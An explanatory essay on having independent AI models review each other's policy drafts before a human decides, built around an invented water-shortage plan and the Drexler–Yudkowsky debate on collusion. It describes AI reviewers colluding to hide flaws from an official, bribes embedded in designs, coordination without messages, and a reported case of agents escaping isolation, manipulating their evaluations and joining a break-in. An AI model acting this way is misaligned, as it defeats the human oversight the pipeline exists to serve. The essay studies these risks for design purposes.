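# Independent AI Models Reviewing Each Other's Policy Proposals Before a Human Decides

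## What the review pipeline is and how it would handle a policy question

Multi-model review is a proposed way to use artificial intelligence in public decisions. One AI model, the *generator*, drafts several possible policies. Other AI models, the *reviewers*, assess the drafts separately, and a human official reads the assessments and decides. All the reviewers of one draft together are the *panel*. The models are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write text in response to instructions.

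The design responds to a shortage of human time and expertise. A capable model can write a forty-page plan in minutes, but the official who must sign it may not have the time or technical knowledge to find an error in it. Asking the same model to check its own plan helps only a little, because whatever led it into the error may also lead it to approve the error. A different model might catch the error, and most of the dispute over the design is about how often that would happen and whether the model would report what it found.

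### A water shortage, step by step

In an invented example, two dry winters have left a region short of 35 million cubic metres of water a year. A ministry has to close the gap within two years, for at most 400 million euros, and without pushing any household below 80 litres per person per day.

Officials write down the question with these limits and attach reservoir levels, well records and a register of irrigation permits. Only they may change the question afterwards. The 80-litre floor is a judgement about what people are owed, and a generator allowed to relax it could make a harsh plan look cheap.

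The generator receives the question and the data, and returns three scenarios. The ministry could ration water and charge heavy users more, build a desalination plant on the coast, or buy 40 million cubic metres a year of irrigation water from farmers upstream and let it flow down to the city. The generator controls only this text, but that gives it a good deal of control because it also determines which options are missing. If it doesn't propose repairing the leaking mains, reviewers who consider only the scenarios they are given will not raise it. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a system where simulated stakeholders debate a policy. A stakeholder that the first module leaves off the list "cannot be recovered downstream". The ministry can reduce the problem by asking each reviewer to name options that the generator left out.

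Five reviewers then each receive the question, the data and the scenarios, and write separate reports. Under this *blind review*, no reviewer learns which model wrote the scenarios or what the others reported, and no reviewer may edit a scenario. In KITA AI, by contrast, simulated stakeholders answer one another's arguments, an unanswered objection counts as conceded, and every module reads from and writes to one shared transcript. This tests arguments harder, but it also lets each participant's view influence the next.

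The ban on editing is a design choice, and one commercial product offers both options. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post by the Microsoft employee gauravanand (2026), describes two modes of the company's research assistant. In Critique mode, OpenAI's GPT drafts a report, then Anthropic's Claude reviews it and writes an improved version before the user sees anything. In Council mode, a GPT model and a Claude model each write a full report, and a judge model adds a summary of where the reports agree and differ. Council keeps both reports intact, so the user can check the summary against them.

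Critique seems to produce better reports. On DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks with a marking scheme for each, it scored 7.0 points above the best system in the benchmark's paper. It also scored higher than Microsoft's single-model version, by 3.33 points for breadth and depth and 2.58 for factual accuracy. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 marked the reports, and a model from the same company had written the drafts. The more serious drawback for a ministry is that a reviewer that rewrites a draft mixes its own judgement into the text, so an official who sees only the improved version cannot tell what the reviewer objected to.

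Five reports on three scenarios are a lot to read, so a person or another model has to condense the objections, which takes judgment. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes an experiment in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge analysed 63 United Nations documents in four ways. One was a script that sent each document to a GPT model separately. It produced 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers cut to nine using criteria they wrote themselves, and whoever writes such criteria "decides which themes exist". In the ministry, a summary could file a remark about falling water levels in wells under "environmental concerns" when the remark meant that the plan would not deliver enough water. The summariser should therefore be allowed to group objections but not to drop any, and each line of the summary should refer back to the full review.

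The official then has the scenarios, the reviews and the summary, and may choose one scenario, combine two, reject all three, or send one back with the objections attached. A revised scenario needs a new review because it is a new text.

A 2025 RAND project resembles the drafting half of this pipeline. *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes how researchers at the American policy institute had a language model draft a policy, then had "virtual stakeholders" judge the draft against their main concerns and suggest changes. The model accepted the suggestions that helped the draft meet the requirements better overall, wrote new provisions, and submitted them to the stakeholders again. The method imitates metaheuristics, search procedures from operations research that improve a solution in small steps. RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025)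 applies it to a strategy against violent crime. The researchers judged the resulting draft much more detailed, and closer to the evidence, than what the model wrote on a plain request. They also called the work a "very small-scale pilot" and considered such drafts fit only to start a human discussion. The project shows that rounds of criticism can improve a draft, but because the stakeholders were descriptions in a prompt, it does not test whether separate models would catch one another's errors.

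### Voting, listing flaws, or calling a human

The ministry still has to decide what the five reviews are for. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has catalogued this idea as a software design pattern called *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, in which several models perform the same task. The system then takes the majority's answer, accepts a result only when all the models agree, or lets a human operator decide after seeing the outputs. The pattern is expected to make the system more fault-tolerant, but the cost of development grows with the number of models. CSIRO lists known uses such as fraud detection and recognising emotions in text, tasks in which an answer is usually right or wrong.

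Suppose the purchase of farm water has a serious flaw that only one of the five reviewers notices. About a third of the water that farmers spread on their fields seeps into an aquifer that supplies the city's own wells. If irrigation stops, the wells lose about 13 million cubic metres a year. The purchase then yields about 27 million instead of the 40 million assumed in the scenario, which is not enough to close the gap of 35 million.

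A panel that votes approves the scenario by four to one. If the panel only lists flaws, the official receives one objection with its reasoning and can ask a hydrologist about it. Under the last arrangement, a human has to examine the scenario before it goes any further because the reviewers disagreed.

Voting is useful when models make many small decisions. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a tool that uses voting to analyse the public's answers to consultations. Several runs of a language model propose themes, officials correct the list after reading a random sample of the answers, and a set of models then decides by majority vote which themes occur in each answer. The tool has processed 200,000 answers this way, and the department found that voting improved the marking. One wrong mark among hundreds of thousands does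 little harm, but a water plan is a single large decision, and the only reviewer who disagrees may be the only one worth listening to. The department's models also all came from one *model family*, Google's Gemini. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a base model or a training process.

Disagreement between models is a useful signal for alerting a human only if it is fairly rare. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods certain shops must stock. When the models could name each comment's main argument freely, all four agreed on 1.4% of the comments and gave three or four different readings of 78.3%. If every disagreement alerted a human, nearly every comment would need human review. When the researchers supplied a list of 17 categories drawn up by experts, full agreement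 rose to 29.9%, and the share of comments with three or four different readings fell to 12.4%. Yet the models' accuracy in choosing the category ranged from 41% to 70%, and the researchers concluded that the list had suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. Whoever designs the ministry's review form therefore also determines, perhaps without noticing, how often a human is alerted.

### Misses, false alarms and collusion

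The four reviewers who didn't mention the aquifer each made a *miss*, a failure to report a real flaw. A *false alarm* is the opposite error, an objection to a sound proposal, such as a claim that the desalination plant would break a coastal law that does not exist. A panel that lists flaws is good at preventing misses but passes every false alarm on to the official. A vote filters out isolated objections, including correct ones.

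The value of five reviewers depends on their *independence*, meaning that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose each reviewer misses this kind of flaw three times in ten. If their misses are independent, all five miss it together about once in 400 cases (0.3⁵). If they always miss the same flaws, all five miss it three times in ten, and the ministry gains nothing from the other four reviewers. Real panels fall between these extremes, and a later section gives the formulas.

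*Diversity* means differences between the reviewers in developer, training data, method, role or the information they receive. It is easier to arrange than independence and easy to confuse with it. The ministry could hire a very diverse panel of five models from five companies, but all five may count the aquifer's water twice if they learned from the same engineering handbooks, which treat water not spread on fields as water saved. A model from the generator's own family might do better if it alone received the well records and was told to reconcile them. Only the reviewers' record of mistakes can show whether their diversity has made them independent.

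*Collusion* is when reviewers misreport or stay silent to further an aim they share with the generator or with each other. For example, the farm-water scenario might hand the yearly allocation of water to an automated exchange run by AI models, and the reviewers' training might have inclined them to favour such arrangements. They could then detect the double counting and leave it out of their reports.

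The official would receive the same five reports, all approving the purchase and none mentioning the aquifer, whether the reviewers made the same honest mistake, colluded to hide the flaw, or reviewed a plan that had no flaw. The official therefore cannot tell from agreement alone whether the plan is sound or the reviewers are in *false agreement*, in which they accept something flawed. The cause of false agreement matters because the remedies differ. Well records and a hydrology checklist may correct an honest mistake, but they do nothing about a reviewer that found the flaw and withheld it.

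### Why policy is a hard case

In many technical fields, people eventually learn who was right. A program passes or fails its tests, and the developers of a review panel can score each reviewer's misses against the answers. Policy questions seldom have known answers to check against. The Department for Transport had this problem even with the modest job of finding themes, and concluded that "ground truth is slippery". In a blind test, half of the themes its tool proposed matched nothing on the human analysts' list, and the department could not tell from the test whether the tool had invented them or the analysts had missed them.

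When real outcomes do show whether a policy worked, they come late and cover only the option the government chose. The ministry will learn in three or four years whether the purchased water arrived, but never how the desalination plant would have done. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) noted in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* that researchers rarely check simulated policy debates against documented outcomes, and they built a collection of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses to make such checks possible. In their tests, keeping all the evidence together in one context predicted policy better than dividing the work among several agents. Forecasting is a different task from finding faults, but the result is a reason not to assume that more models means better judgement.

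Reviewers can also disagree without any of them being wrong. One may object to the purchase because farm labourers will lose their jobs, while another may favour it because it spares city households, and well records can't settle which matters more. Tech Policy Press' *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* describes a study in which commercial models performed the same structured analysis but divided their attention differently among security, safety, civil rights, competition and economic resilience. So a split panel may reflect a conflict of values, which is for the official to settle. KITA AI treats disagreement this way and reports it to decision-makers as a finding, with the reasons for each position.

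Agreement on values can mislead as well. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) asked models how proposed American regulations should change and compared their answers with public comments. Opposition made up 5.1% of the models' claims and 30.4% of the human ones, though the models were asked for changes, which may explain part of that gap. Most of the models agreed most often with comments from government bodies and least often with those from labour unions. The models tested, which included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Llama 3, are no longer the newest. Still, a panel with these tendencies might suggest a dozen improvements to the farm-water purchase without any reviewer arguing that the ministry should drop it or raising the labourers' objection.

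Defenders of the pipeline, including Eric Drexler and Kenji Doya, who have each proposed versions of it, think a human can get reliable advice from models they can't trust individually by having the models check one another. Some critics think reviewers capable enough to be useful could also cooperate with the generator and each other against the human. Others think models built in similar ways will miss the same flaws by accident, and don't expect them to conspire.

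## The case for using untrusted AI models to check one another

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, has made the fullest argument that people could get sound advice from AI systems they have no reason to trust. He focuses on systems far more capable than today's, which usually cause the most worry. Suppose the ministry asked a superintelligent system, one much more capable than any human, for a water plan, and the system had aims of its own. Nobody at the ministry could check the plan unaided. A second superintelligent system could, but many AI safety researchers dismissed this idea because they assumed the two would cover for each other.

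Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that such collusion is fragile and that builders can readily prevent it. The argument assumes that each "oracle", a system that only answers questions, may want to deceive, and the aim is to find arrangements in which deception would fail. A bank does something similar when it has one employee record the cash and another count it, so that the books can be reliable even if either employee might steal.

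Drexler needs to show only that some arrangements prevent collusion, while anyone who rejects the whole approach has to show that none could. The 2019 report quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who wrote in 2015 that the argument for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions" and that nobody had yet spelled it out. That is a fair reply to a blanket dismissal, but it is less useful to the ministry, which needs to know whether its particular panel is one of the arrangements that work.

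The idea is older than the report. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which restated the idea in 2025, Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged Drexler to publish it. Minsky had told *Life* magazine in 1970 that if computers got control, "we might never get it back".

### Dividing the work

In 2023 Drexler set the argument within a broader design, the open agency model, which divides planning and action among several models. Some write many different plans on request, most of which are discarded, others criticise the plans, and others carry out the chosen one within a fixed budget and schedule. People thinking about AI risk often picture instead a single agent that makes plans, carries them out and may resist anyone who tries to change its goals. In an open agency, one system has to hand its plan to another, so the plan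 has to exist as a text, which people can also read.

The model divides the work into roles, but Drexler allows one very capable system to fill several of them. If a ministry used a single system as both generator and reviewer, it would lose the differences between systems that the argument about collusion depends on.

The 2025 version distinguishes four tasks. Competing models propose plans. Humans choose among them, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and other systems oversee the work and report to humans, who can revise the plan. The review pipeline covers only the first two tasks, and it uses only one generator, whereas Drexler proposes several. A second generator, instructed to outdo the first, might well have proposed repairing the leaking mains. If all five reviewers overlooked the aquifer, an oversight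 system monitoring the wells after the farm-water purchase began could still warn the ministry within months.

Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026) went further, describing a structure so robust that "no component is critical". The ministry's pipeline falls short, because a careless summariser or an official who reads only the summary could undo the work of the whole panel.

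### Six conditions that hinder collusion

The core of the argument is a list of paired conditions. In each pair, one condition helps colluders and the other hinders them. The 2019 report lists five pairs, and the 2025 version adds another about communication.

Two of the conditions that hinder collusion, having many actors and letting a single defector ruin the plan, work only in combination. Here, the defector would be a reviewer that reports the flaw. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of joining a cover-up, whatever the others do. If the panel lists flaws, one honest report is enough to warn the official, so a cover-up needs all five reviewers and succeeds 17% of the time (0.7⁵). With nine reviewers, it succeeds 4% of the time. If the panel decides by majority vote, a cover-up needs only three of the five and succeeds 84% of the time. Increasing the panel to nine then raises the figure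 to 90%.

The builder should use several reviewers and send every report directly to the official, without having the reviewers vote first. Drexler wrote in 2019 that the potential for collusion decreases as the number of actors grows. The 2025 text makes the weaker, safer claim that more actors "can" make collusion harder.

Colluders also do better when they are similar. The builder can make the models less alike by choosing them from different developers and giving them opposed objectives, for example by rewarding the generator in training for plans that withstand review and the reviewers for finding flaws that people later confirm. The builder must also check that the models really differ, since two products with different names may share a base model. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests that platforms could require documents on each model's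 architecture, training data, objectives and capabilities. For openly released models, they could also ask about later fine-tuning and the standing instructions a model receives. These documents would reveal a shared base model, but the builder would still have to measure how often models with different base models make the same mistakes.

Drexler later added a condition on communication. The builder lets information flow only along a few chosen paths, and blind review is one way to do this. Telling the models not to confer would be a weak barrier, just as a human referee can break a promise not to look up an author's name. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system that relies on access controls instead. A Composer drafts a text, a Corroborator checks it against the sources, and a Critic judges the argument without seeing the sources, because the software gives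 it no way to open the files.

Over 474 writing tasks, the Corroborator classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Completed texts took 4.3 rounds on average, and their quality scores rose by 79% from first draft to last. A completed task cost 29 US cents, so this kind of separation is cheap. But Waites ran no comparison without the separation, so the improvement may have come from repeated criticism of any kind. All the agents also came from one model family, Claude 4.5. They had no reason to confer, so the results don't show how well the separation would hold against models that tried to get around it.

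Models that interact repeatedly can collude by trading favours. A reviewer might stay silent about problems in this year's plan, expecting the generator to return the favour next year, and it can punish a generator that doesn't. To prevent this, the builder runs a fixed model on each plan from a fresh start, with no memory of earlier reviews and no information about what the official decided. But then the reviewers can't learn from the ministry's past mistakes unless somebody writes the lessons into their instructions.

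The remaining condition concerns what the reviewers know about their own situation. To coordinate, colluders need to know who else is involved and that the others know it too. Blind review already hides who wrote the plan, and the builder can also withhold how many reviewers there are and which models they run on. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* recommends giving each system only information relevant to its task, but a ministry could easily take this too far. It should tell reviewers little about the panel but share information about water freely, because no reviewer can catch the double counting in the farm-water purchase without the well records.

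Drexler adds that good builders would do most of this anyway, because competing proposals give better answers than a single one, varied critics find more errors, and fixed models behave more predictably. If that is right, protection against collusion requires almost nothing extra. The evidence for dividing up information is more mixed, since it made policy predictions worse in the tests by Le, Bui and colleagues.

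The argument is weakest for systems so capable that they could infer one another's existence from scraps of information and coordinate without communicating. Drexler answers in a footnote that such systems would also infer the existence of others unlike themselves, including some acting as judges or competitors, and would conclude that deception was too risky. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic, expects them to cooperate against the humans anyway. Drexler's answer works only if the systems differ in more than brand name and job title, and deeply enough for each to doubt that the others would keep quiet about a deception.

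### Democracy and peer review as models

Drexler's conditions come from elementary game theory. Doya, Ema and colleagues (2022) arrived at a similar design by looking at human institutions. In *Social impact and governance of AI and neurotechnologies*, they note that humans are arguably the most dangerous species, but societies have found ways to limit the damage. Term limits and the separation of powers keep any one group from controlling the state, antitrust law does the same for the economy, and peer review exposes flaws in prominent scientific theories.

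Doya and colleagues want to treat AI in the same way, with no single program having unlimited control. They propose that several open-source programs with overlapping abilities provide services, and that different kinds of AI agents that can explain their answers form committees or review one another's work. Their worry is partly different from Drexler's, because they think the most immediate danger is human extremists exploiting autonomous agents. A committee guards against that as well, because an extremist would have to capture most of its members.

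The demand for explanations matters a good deal in the ministry's case because an official can check a reviewer's reasoning without trusting the reviewer. Using different kinds of models may also help. Copies of one model could pass each other their internal numerical states, which people can't read. Different kinds of models don't have these internal states in common, so they need some shared language. Doya and colleagues consider how to make that language both efficient and understandable to humans an open research problem.

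They also insist that humans take part in every decision except simple, routine ones. Organisations without diverse opinions often make bad decisions, and one made up only of AI agents would lack human opinions. The agents will also never learn perfectly what people want.

This argument's analogy is weak in one respect, because an AI reviewer has no stake comparable to a person's. A minister who fails can lose an election, and a scientist who approves bad papers risks a reputation built over decades. The operators of an AI reviewer, meaning the people or organisations that run it, can copy or replace it overnight. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, therefore wants to hold the operators responsible, since they remain even when an agent does not.

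Törnberg, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, proposes seven principles drawn from research on how human groups cooperate and arrive at reliable knowledge. The most relevant to a review panel is independence. Reviewers should come from different operators and, where possible, from different model families, because two operators may well be running the same model. Each reviewer should record its judgement before seeing the others'. The institution should record which model produced each review, so that people can later trace errors that several reviewers share.

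Recording judgements before any discussion, rather than banning discussion altogether, still lets reviewers test one another's arguments. Formal models of scientific communities show that more communication can sometimes bring a group to agreement too early. With a record of the first round, the ministry could allow a second round in which the reviewers respond to each other, and the official could see who changed position and why. For example, the official could see that a reviewer dropped its objection about the aquifer after reading four approvals.

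Another of Törnberg's principles is to separate functions that need different standards of judgement. For example, a scientific journal could decide whether a finding is sound without also deciding how much attention it deserves. Under this principle, the ministry would ask the reviewers whether the purchase will deliver the water, and leave the official to decide whether the water is worth the farm labourers' jobs.

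Törnberg presents the principles as hypotheses, because rules that work among people may fail among AI agents. The proposed test is to give matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, such as independent reviews in one group and joint deliberation in another. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that applies several of the principles, but offers it as an illustration and reports no results from it.

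### Approval by k of n reviewers

A reviewer can be perfectly honest and still be wrong, and against honest mistakes the case for a panel is mostly arithmetic. Take five reviewers whose mistakes are independent. Each misses the flaw in 20% of bad proposals and raises a false alarm about 10% of good ones. All five miss the same flaw 0.032% of the time (0.2⁵), or about once in 3,100 bad proposals, whereas a single reviewer misses one in five. A rule that all five must approve is therefore very safe. It is also wasteful, because only 59% of good proposals get through (0.9⁵). Looser rules trade some of the safety for fewer wrongful rejections:

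| Approvals needed, out of five | Bad proposals that pass | Good proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.032% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.67% | 92% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 99% |

Requiring approval from four out of five reviewers looks like a sensible compromise for ordinary work. The farm-water purchase would have passed under this rule, because only one reviewer objected to it.

If the generator can try again after a rejection, a strict rule takes more time and money but no longer leaves the ministry without a plan. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes such a procedure. A generator writes a draft, and *n* checkers each approve or reject it separately. If at least *k* approve, the draft goes out. Otherwise the generator writes a new one from scratch, and the checkers review that.

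Suppose each checker approves a given draft with probability *a*. The chance that the draft passes is

$$P(a) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} a^i (1-a)^{n-i}$$

Let *b* be the share of drafts that are bad, and let checkers approve good drafts at the rate $a_g$ and bad ones at the rate $a_b$. Then the share of approved drafts that are bad is

$$\frac{b\,P(a_b)}{b\,P(a_b) + (1-b)\,P(a_g)}$$

The average cost per approved plan, measured in drafts, is $(1 + nc)$ divided by the same denominator, where *c* is the cost of one check divided by the cost of one draft. If half of the generator's drafts are bad and all five reviewers from the example must approve, 0.054% of approved plans are bad, and the generator writes between three and four drafts per approved plan on average.

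Watts and Sokol tried the procedure on two small tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Without checkers, its final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. With six checkers, 15.6% of the approved answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of a single draft. In the second task, a customer-service bot had to keep a password secret from a user trying to trick it. It revealed the password in 11 of 50 trials without checkers and in 3.2% of approved replies with them.

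The paper says both experiments used a threshold of four approvals out of six. But its formula and measured approval rates give the published predictions of 15.5% and 2.2% only if the threshold is three. With a threshold of four, they give about 3.7% and 0.35%. The actual results therefore roughly match the theory, but apparently for a threshold of three rather than the stated four.

The larger claim is that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending rises. In the simpler of two estimates, which assumes all bad drafts are equally easy to spot, each tenfold reduction in failures costs an extra 3.8 times the price of one draft on the maths task and about 3.5 times on the password task. The other estimate allows for some bad drafts being more convincing than others, which raises those figures to 9.9 and 13.4. Watts and Sokol extrapolate as far as one failure in a trillion, but their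 samples of only 100 and 50 drafts could easily have missed a rare and very convincing bad one.

Such a draft would defeat the scheme, as the proof in the paper's appendix shows. The exponential fall is guaranteed if, among all the outputs the generator might produce, the one with the strictly highest approval rate is safe. As the number of checkers grows, the share of them that approve a draft settles close to that draft's own approval rate. The builder raises the number of required approvals, *k*, in step with the number of checkers, *n*, and keeps the ratio between them just below the highest approval rate of any draft. Every other draft then becomes exponentially less likely to pass, while the computation required grows only in proportion to *n*. Preferring good drafts on average is not enough, because the procedure increasingly selects the draft with the highest approval rate, even if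 that draft is unsafe.

Suppose each checker has an 80% chance of approving a flawed farm-water purchase, but only a 70% chance of approving a sound desalination plan, because it looks expensive. The generator drafts the two equally often. With 20 checkers and a threshold of 15 approvals, about 66% of the approved plans are the flawed purchase. With 100 checkers and a threshold of 75, that share rises to about 85%, so the ministry gets a worse result from five times as much checking.

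Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when the number of possible outputs is extremely large, as it is for policy plans. Their checkers were also copies of the same or very similar models. Using more copies averages out a model's random errors, but a consistent blind spot still affects the approval rate. A different model helps if it approves the attractive but flawed plan less often, which is the main reason to use different models even when nobody suspects collusion.

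### What the position assumes

For this approach to work, at least one reviewer must be able to see the flaw. It is most promising where finding a fault is easier than writing a faultless plan, which Watts and Sokol believe is true of many engineering and design problems. In a water plan, for example, a reviewer with the well records needs only a little hydrology to find the double counting. Judging how farming towns will fare after ten years without irrigation is much harder, and a reviewer may be no better at it than the generator.

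The calculation also depends heavily on the reviewers' errors being independent. Suppose that 1% of bad proposals contain a flaw that none of the five models can recognise. The panel then misses at least 1% of bad proposals, about thirty times the 0.032% calculated above, and adding reviewers with the same blind spot does not lower that minimum. Similarly, the panel protects against collusion only if at least one competent reviewer refuses to take part and its report reaches the official intact.

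Drexler also explicitly assumes that builders can control what information reaches each system. That control failed in July 2026 in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. About 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work in isolation, but Törnberg recounts that they discovered an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reviewer that can only read a plan and write a report has far less opportunity to do such things than an agent equipped for hacking, but the ministry would still have to test its reviewers' isolation before relying on it.

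Finally, the official has to be able to judge a lone objection. In the example with five independent reviewers, 41% of good proposals draw at least one false alarm, so an official who rejected every plan that met an objection would reject many sound ones. The official would have to recognise that the report about the aquifer, unlike these false alarms, was right.

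## The case that capable reviewers would cooperate against the human

The official can weigh a lone objection only if some reviewer raises one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that sufficiently capable reviewers wouldn't raise one. Drexler posted the argument about collusion on an AI safety forum in 2022, and Yudkowsky replied in the comments.

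Yudkowsky imagined 20 systems much more intelligent than the people overseeing them. All 20 would do better by cooperating than by informing on one another. They could predict one another well enough to cooperate without communicating, but people would be left out because they can't predict the systems nearly as well. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), had already called this outcome the "natural and obvious equilibrium". In an equilibrium, no participant can do better by changing course alone.

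### What silence would be worth

One version of the farm-water purchase hands the yearly allocation of water to an exchange run by AI models. Suppose the ministry has hired 20 reviewers far more capable than its staff, each with its own aims. If all of them stay silent about the exchange's purpose, the official signs, and the reviewers can divide the influence later. If one reports the plot, the official rejects the plan and may shut the whole panel down.

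*AGI Ruin* gives a more extreme example. One AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. Another checks the designs and secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the designs through, which it can do without knowing what the checker wants. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design. The new superintelligence will divide the universe between the two AIs. A human inspector would overlook the code, but a superhuman checker would recognise it.

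The simpler version is a problem for the review pipeline because the offer is in the proposal itself. Blind review can stop the reviewers from talking to one another, but they all have to read the plan. The official might see a clause giving the exchange's operators wide discretion as routine drafting, while the reviewers read it as an offer.

One might hope that systems with different goals would refuse such offers. A participant in the discussion argued that two AIs with different plans for the universe are in a zero-sum contest, so any alliance between them can only be temporary. Another participant, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, answered that this gets the payoffs wrong. In a *constant-sum game*, the players' payoffs add up to the same total whatever happens, so one player can gain only what another loses. A zero-sum game is the case where the total is zero. Two AIs facing humans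 who might switch them both off are usually not in such a game:

| Outcome | Different goals (A, B) | Exactly opposite goals (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| A gains control | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| B gains control | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Humans shut both down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Both stay silent, then toss a coin for control | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the AIs' goals are different but not opposite, each expects half a point from staying silent and nothing from a shutdown. Even a 1% chance of control would be better than none. Each AI is indifferent between the coin toss and the shutdown only if their goals are exactly opposite, because the other's victory is then as bad for it as its own would be good. The AIs may well stop cooperating later, but that doesn't help the ministry if the official has already signed.

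The table leaves out the reward a reviewer would get for reporting a plot. Suppose control of the exchange is worth 100 points, the plot works half the time if nobody reports it, and the reviewers share the proceeds equally. With two reviewers, silence is worth 25 points to each. With 20, it is worth 2.5, so a reward worth 3 points would be enough to get one of them to report. A reward can therefore make reviewers inform on each other even if their goals aren't opposed, but it has to compete with what they expect to gain from the plot. *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, compares human rewards to two extra paperclips offered to a system that is dividing up the galaxy. A regional water plan is a much smaller prize, unless the reviewers treat it as a step towards a larger one.

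Builders could also take Drexler's advice about opposed objectives to its limit and try to give two AIs exactly opposite goals. Yudkowsky granted that at least one of them might then have a reason to inform on the other, but doubted that anyone could make such a pair with current training methods. Another participant thought it would be easy, since changing a sign turns "maximise paperclips" into "minimise paperclips". That reverses the reward, but the goal a system acquires in training may differ from the one its builder rewarded. *AGI Ruin* compares training with natural selection, which optimised our ancestors strictly for one thing and produced people who want many other things.

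### Cooperation without messages

Separating the reviewers may not keep them from striking a bargain, even if each would gain by stopping the other. Paul Christiano's *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015) describes a small game in which two AI agents can each steal a cookie once a day. A successful theft is worth 1 point, but if the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 points and the other agent gains 1. Although each agent profits by stopping the other, both do better if neither interferes. When both steal, each gains 1 point if neither interferes and loses 1 point if both do.

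Christiano assumed away the ways agents could reach a bargain, one at a time, and kept finding others. Agents that can make binding promises will each promise to interfere only if the other does. Without such promises, agents that meet every day can tolerate each other's thefts because interfering would bring retaliation the next day. Agents that meet only once might still read each other's reasoning, or treat whatever they observe of each other as a signal. If none of that is possible, one agent might simulate the other. Christiano wasn't sure the list was complete.

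Yudkowsky relies on a route of this last kind, in which each system estimates how likely the range of systems it might be dealing with are to cooperate, and cooperates if the estimate is high enough. *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* explains why these estimates might be accurate. For any goal and situation, some action is best, and better reasoners find it more often. Very good reasoners should therefore come to reason alike, whatever their goals, and each could predict the others by examining its own reasoning. The essay compares them to two suspects who know each other so well that they give the police the same alibi without having agreed on one.

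A system might pretend to cooperate while planning to betray the others. According to the essay, the others would reason the same way and plan the same betrayal, which would leave them all worse off than if they had cooperated. Each system would see this and so would actually cooperate.

This step is open to doubt, because reviewers that reason equally well may still have different information. A reviewer that has seen only a water plan may know little about who else is reading it. The reviewers could also divide control of an exchange in many ways, and good reasoning alone isn't enough to settle on one. But they could decide that later. For now they only have to leave something out of a report, which takes very little coordination.

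Systems that could read one another's code wouldn't have to guess what the others would do. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the ideal form of the agreements Yudkowsky expects. The systems inspect each other's code and negotiate terms that give each as much control over the future as it could otherwise expect. They then adopt a shared utility function, which ranks outcomes according to the deal. A ministry can prevent this more easily than it can prevent guesswork, because it can give reviewers the plan without giving them any system's code.

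Drexler replied to Yudkowsky that dismissing a promising approach calls for "something like a theorem, not handwaving about generic 'smart entities'". Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof from anyone. He wrote that some possible set of 20 superintelligences surely contains an informer, but that the harder question is which systems people can produce with current training methods. Another participant thought Drexler's standard didn't help with choosing between approaches, because that choice depends on what is likely as well as what is possible. Drexler agreed that likelihoods matter.

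### The same 20 reviewers, independent or alike

The chance that a plot stays hidden depends heavily on how similar the reviewers are. Suppose each of the 20 has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, all of them stay silent about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so the official hears of the plot about 88% of the time, even though nearly all the reviewers are disloyal. If they reason so similarly that they always decide alike, they stay silent 90% of the time, and adding another 180 of the same kind would not change that.

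Real panels could fall in between. If the 20 reviewers are four models running as five copies each, and copies decide alike, all 20 stay silent 66% of the time (0.9⁴). With ten models running as two copies each, they all stay silent 35% of the time. Drexler accepted that copies are a problem and recommended counting several copies as one source of information for some purposes. Yudkowsky's claim implies that even models from different companies would decide alike once they reasoned well enough.

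Testing the reviewers one at a time would not show the ministry whether they are independent or alike. In both cases, each reviewer reports about ten of 100 planted plots, and each plot draws two reports on average. But only about 12 plots go unreported if the reviewers are independent, whereas if they are alike, 90 go unreported and all 20 reviewers report the other ten. To tell which panel it has, the ministry has to record which reviewers report a plot when they all review the same plan.

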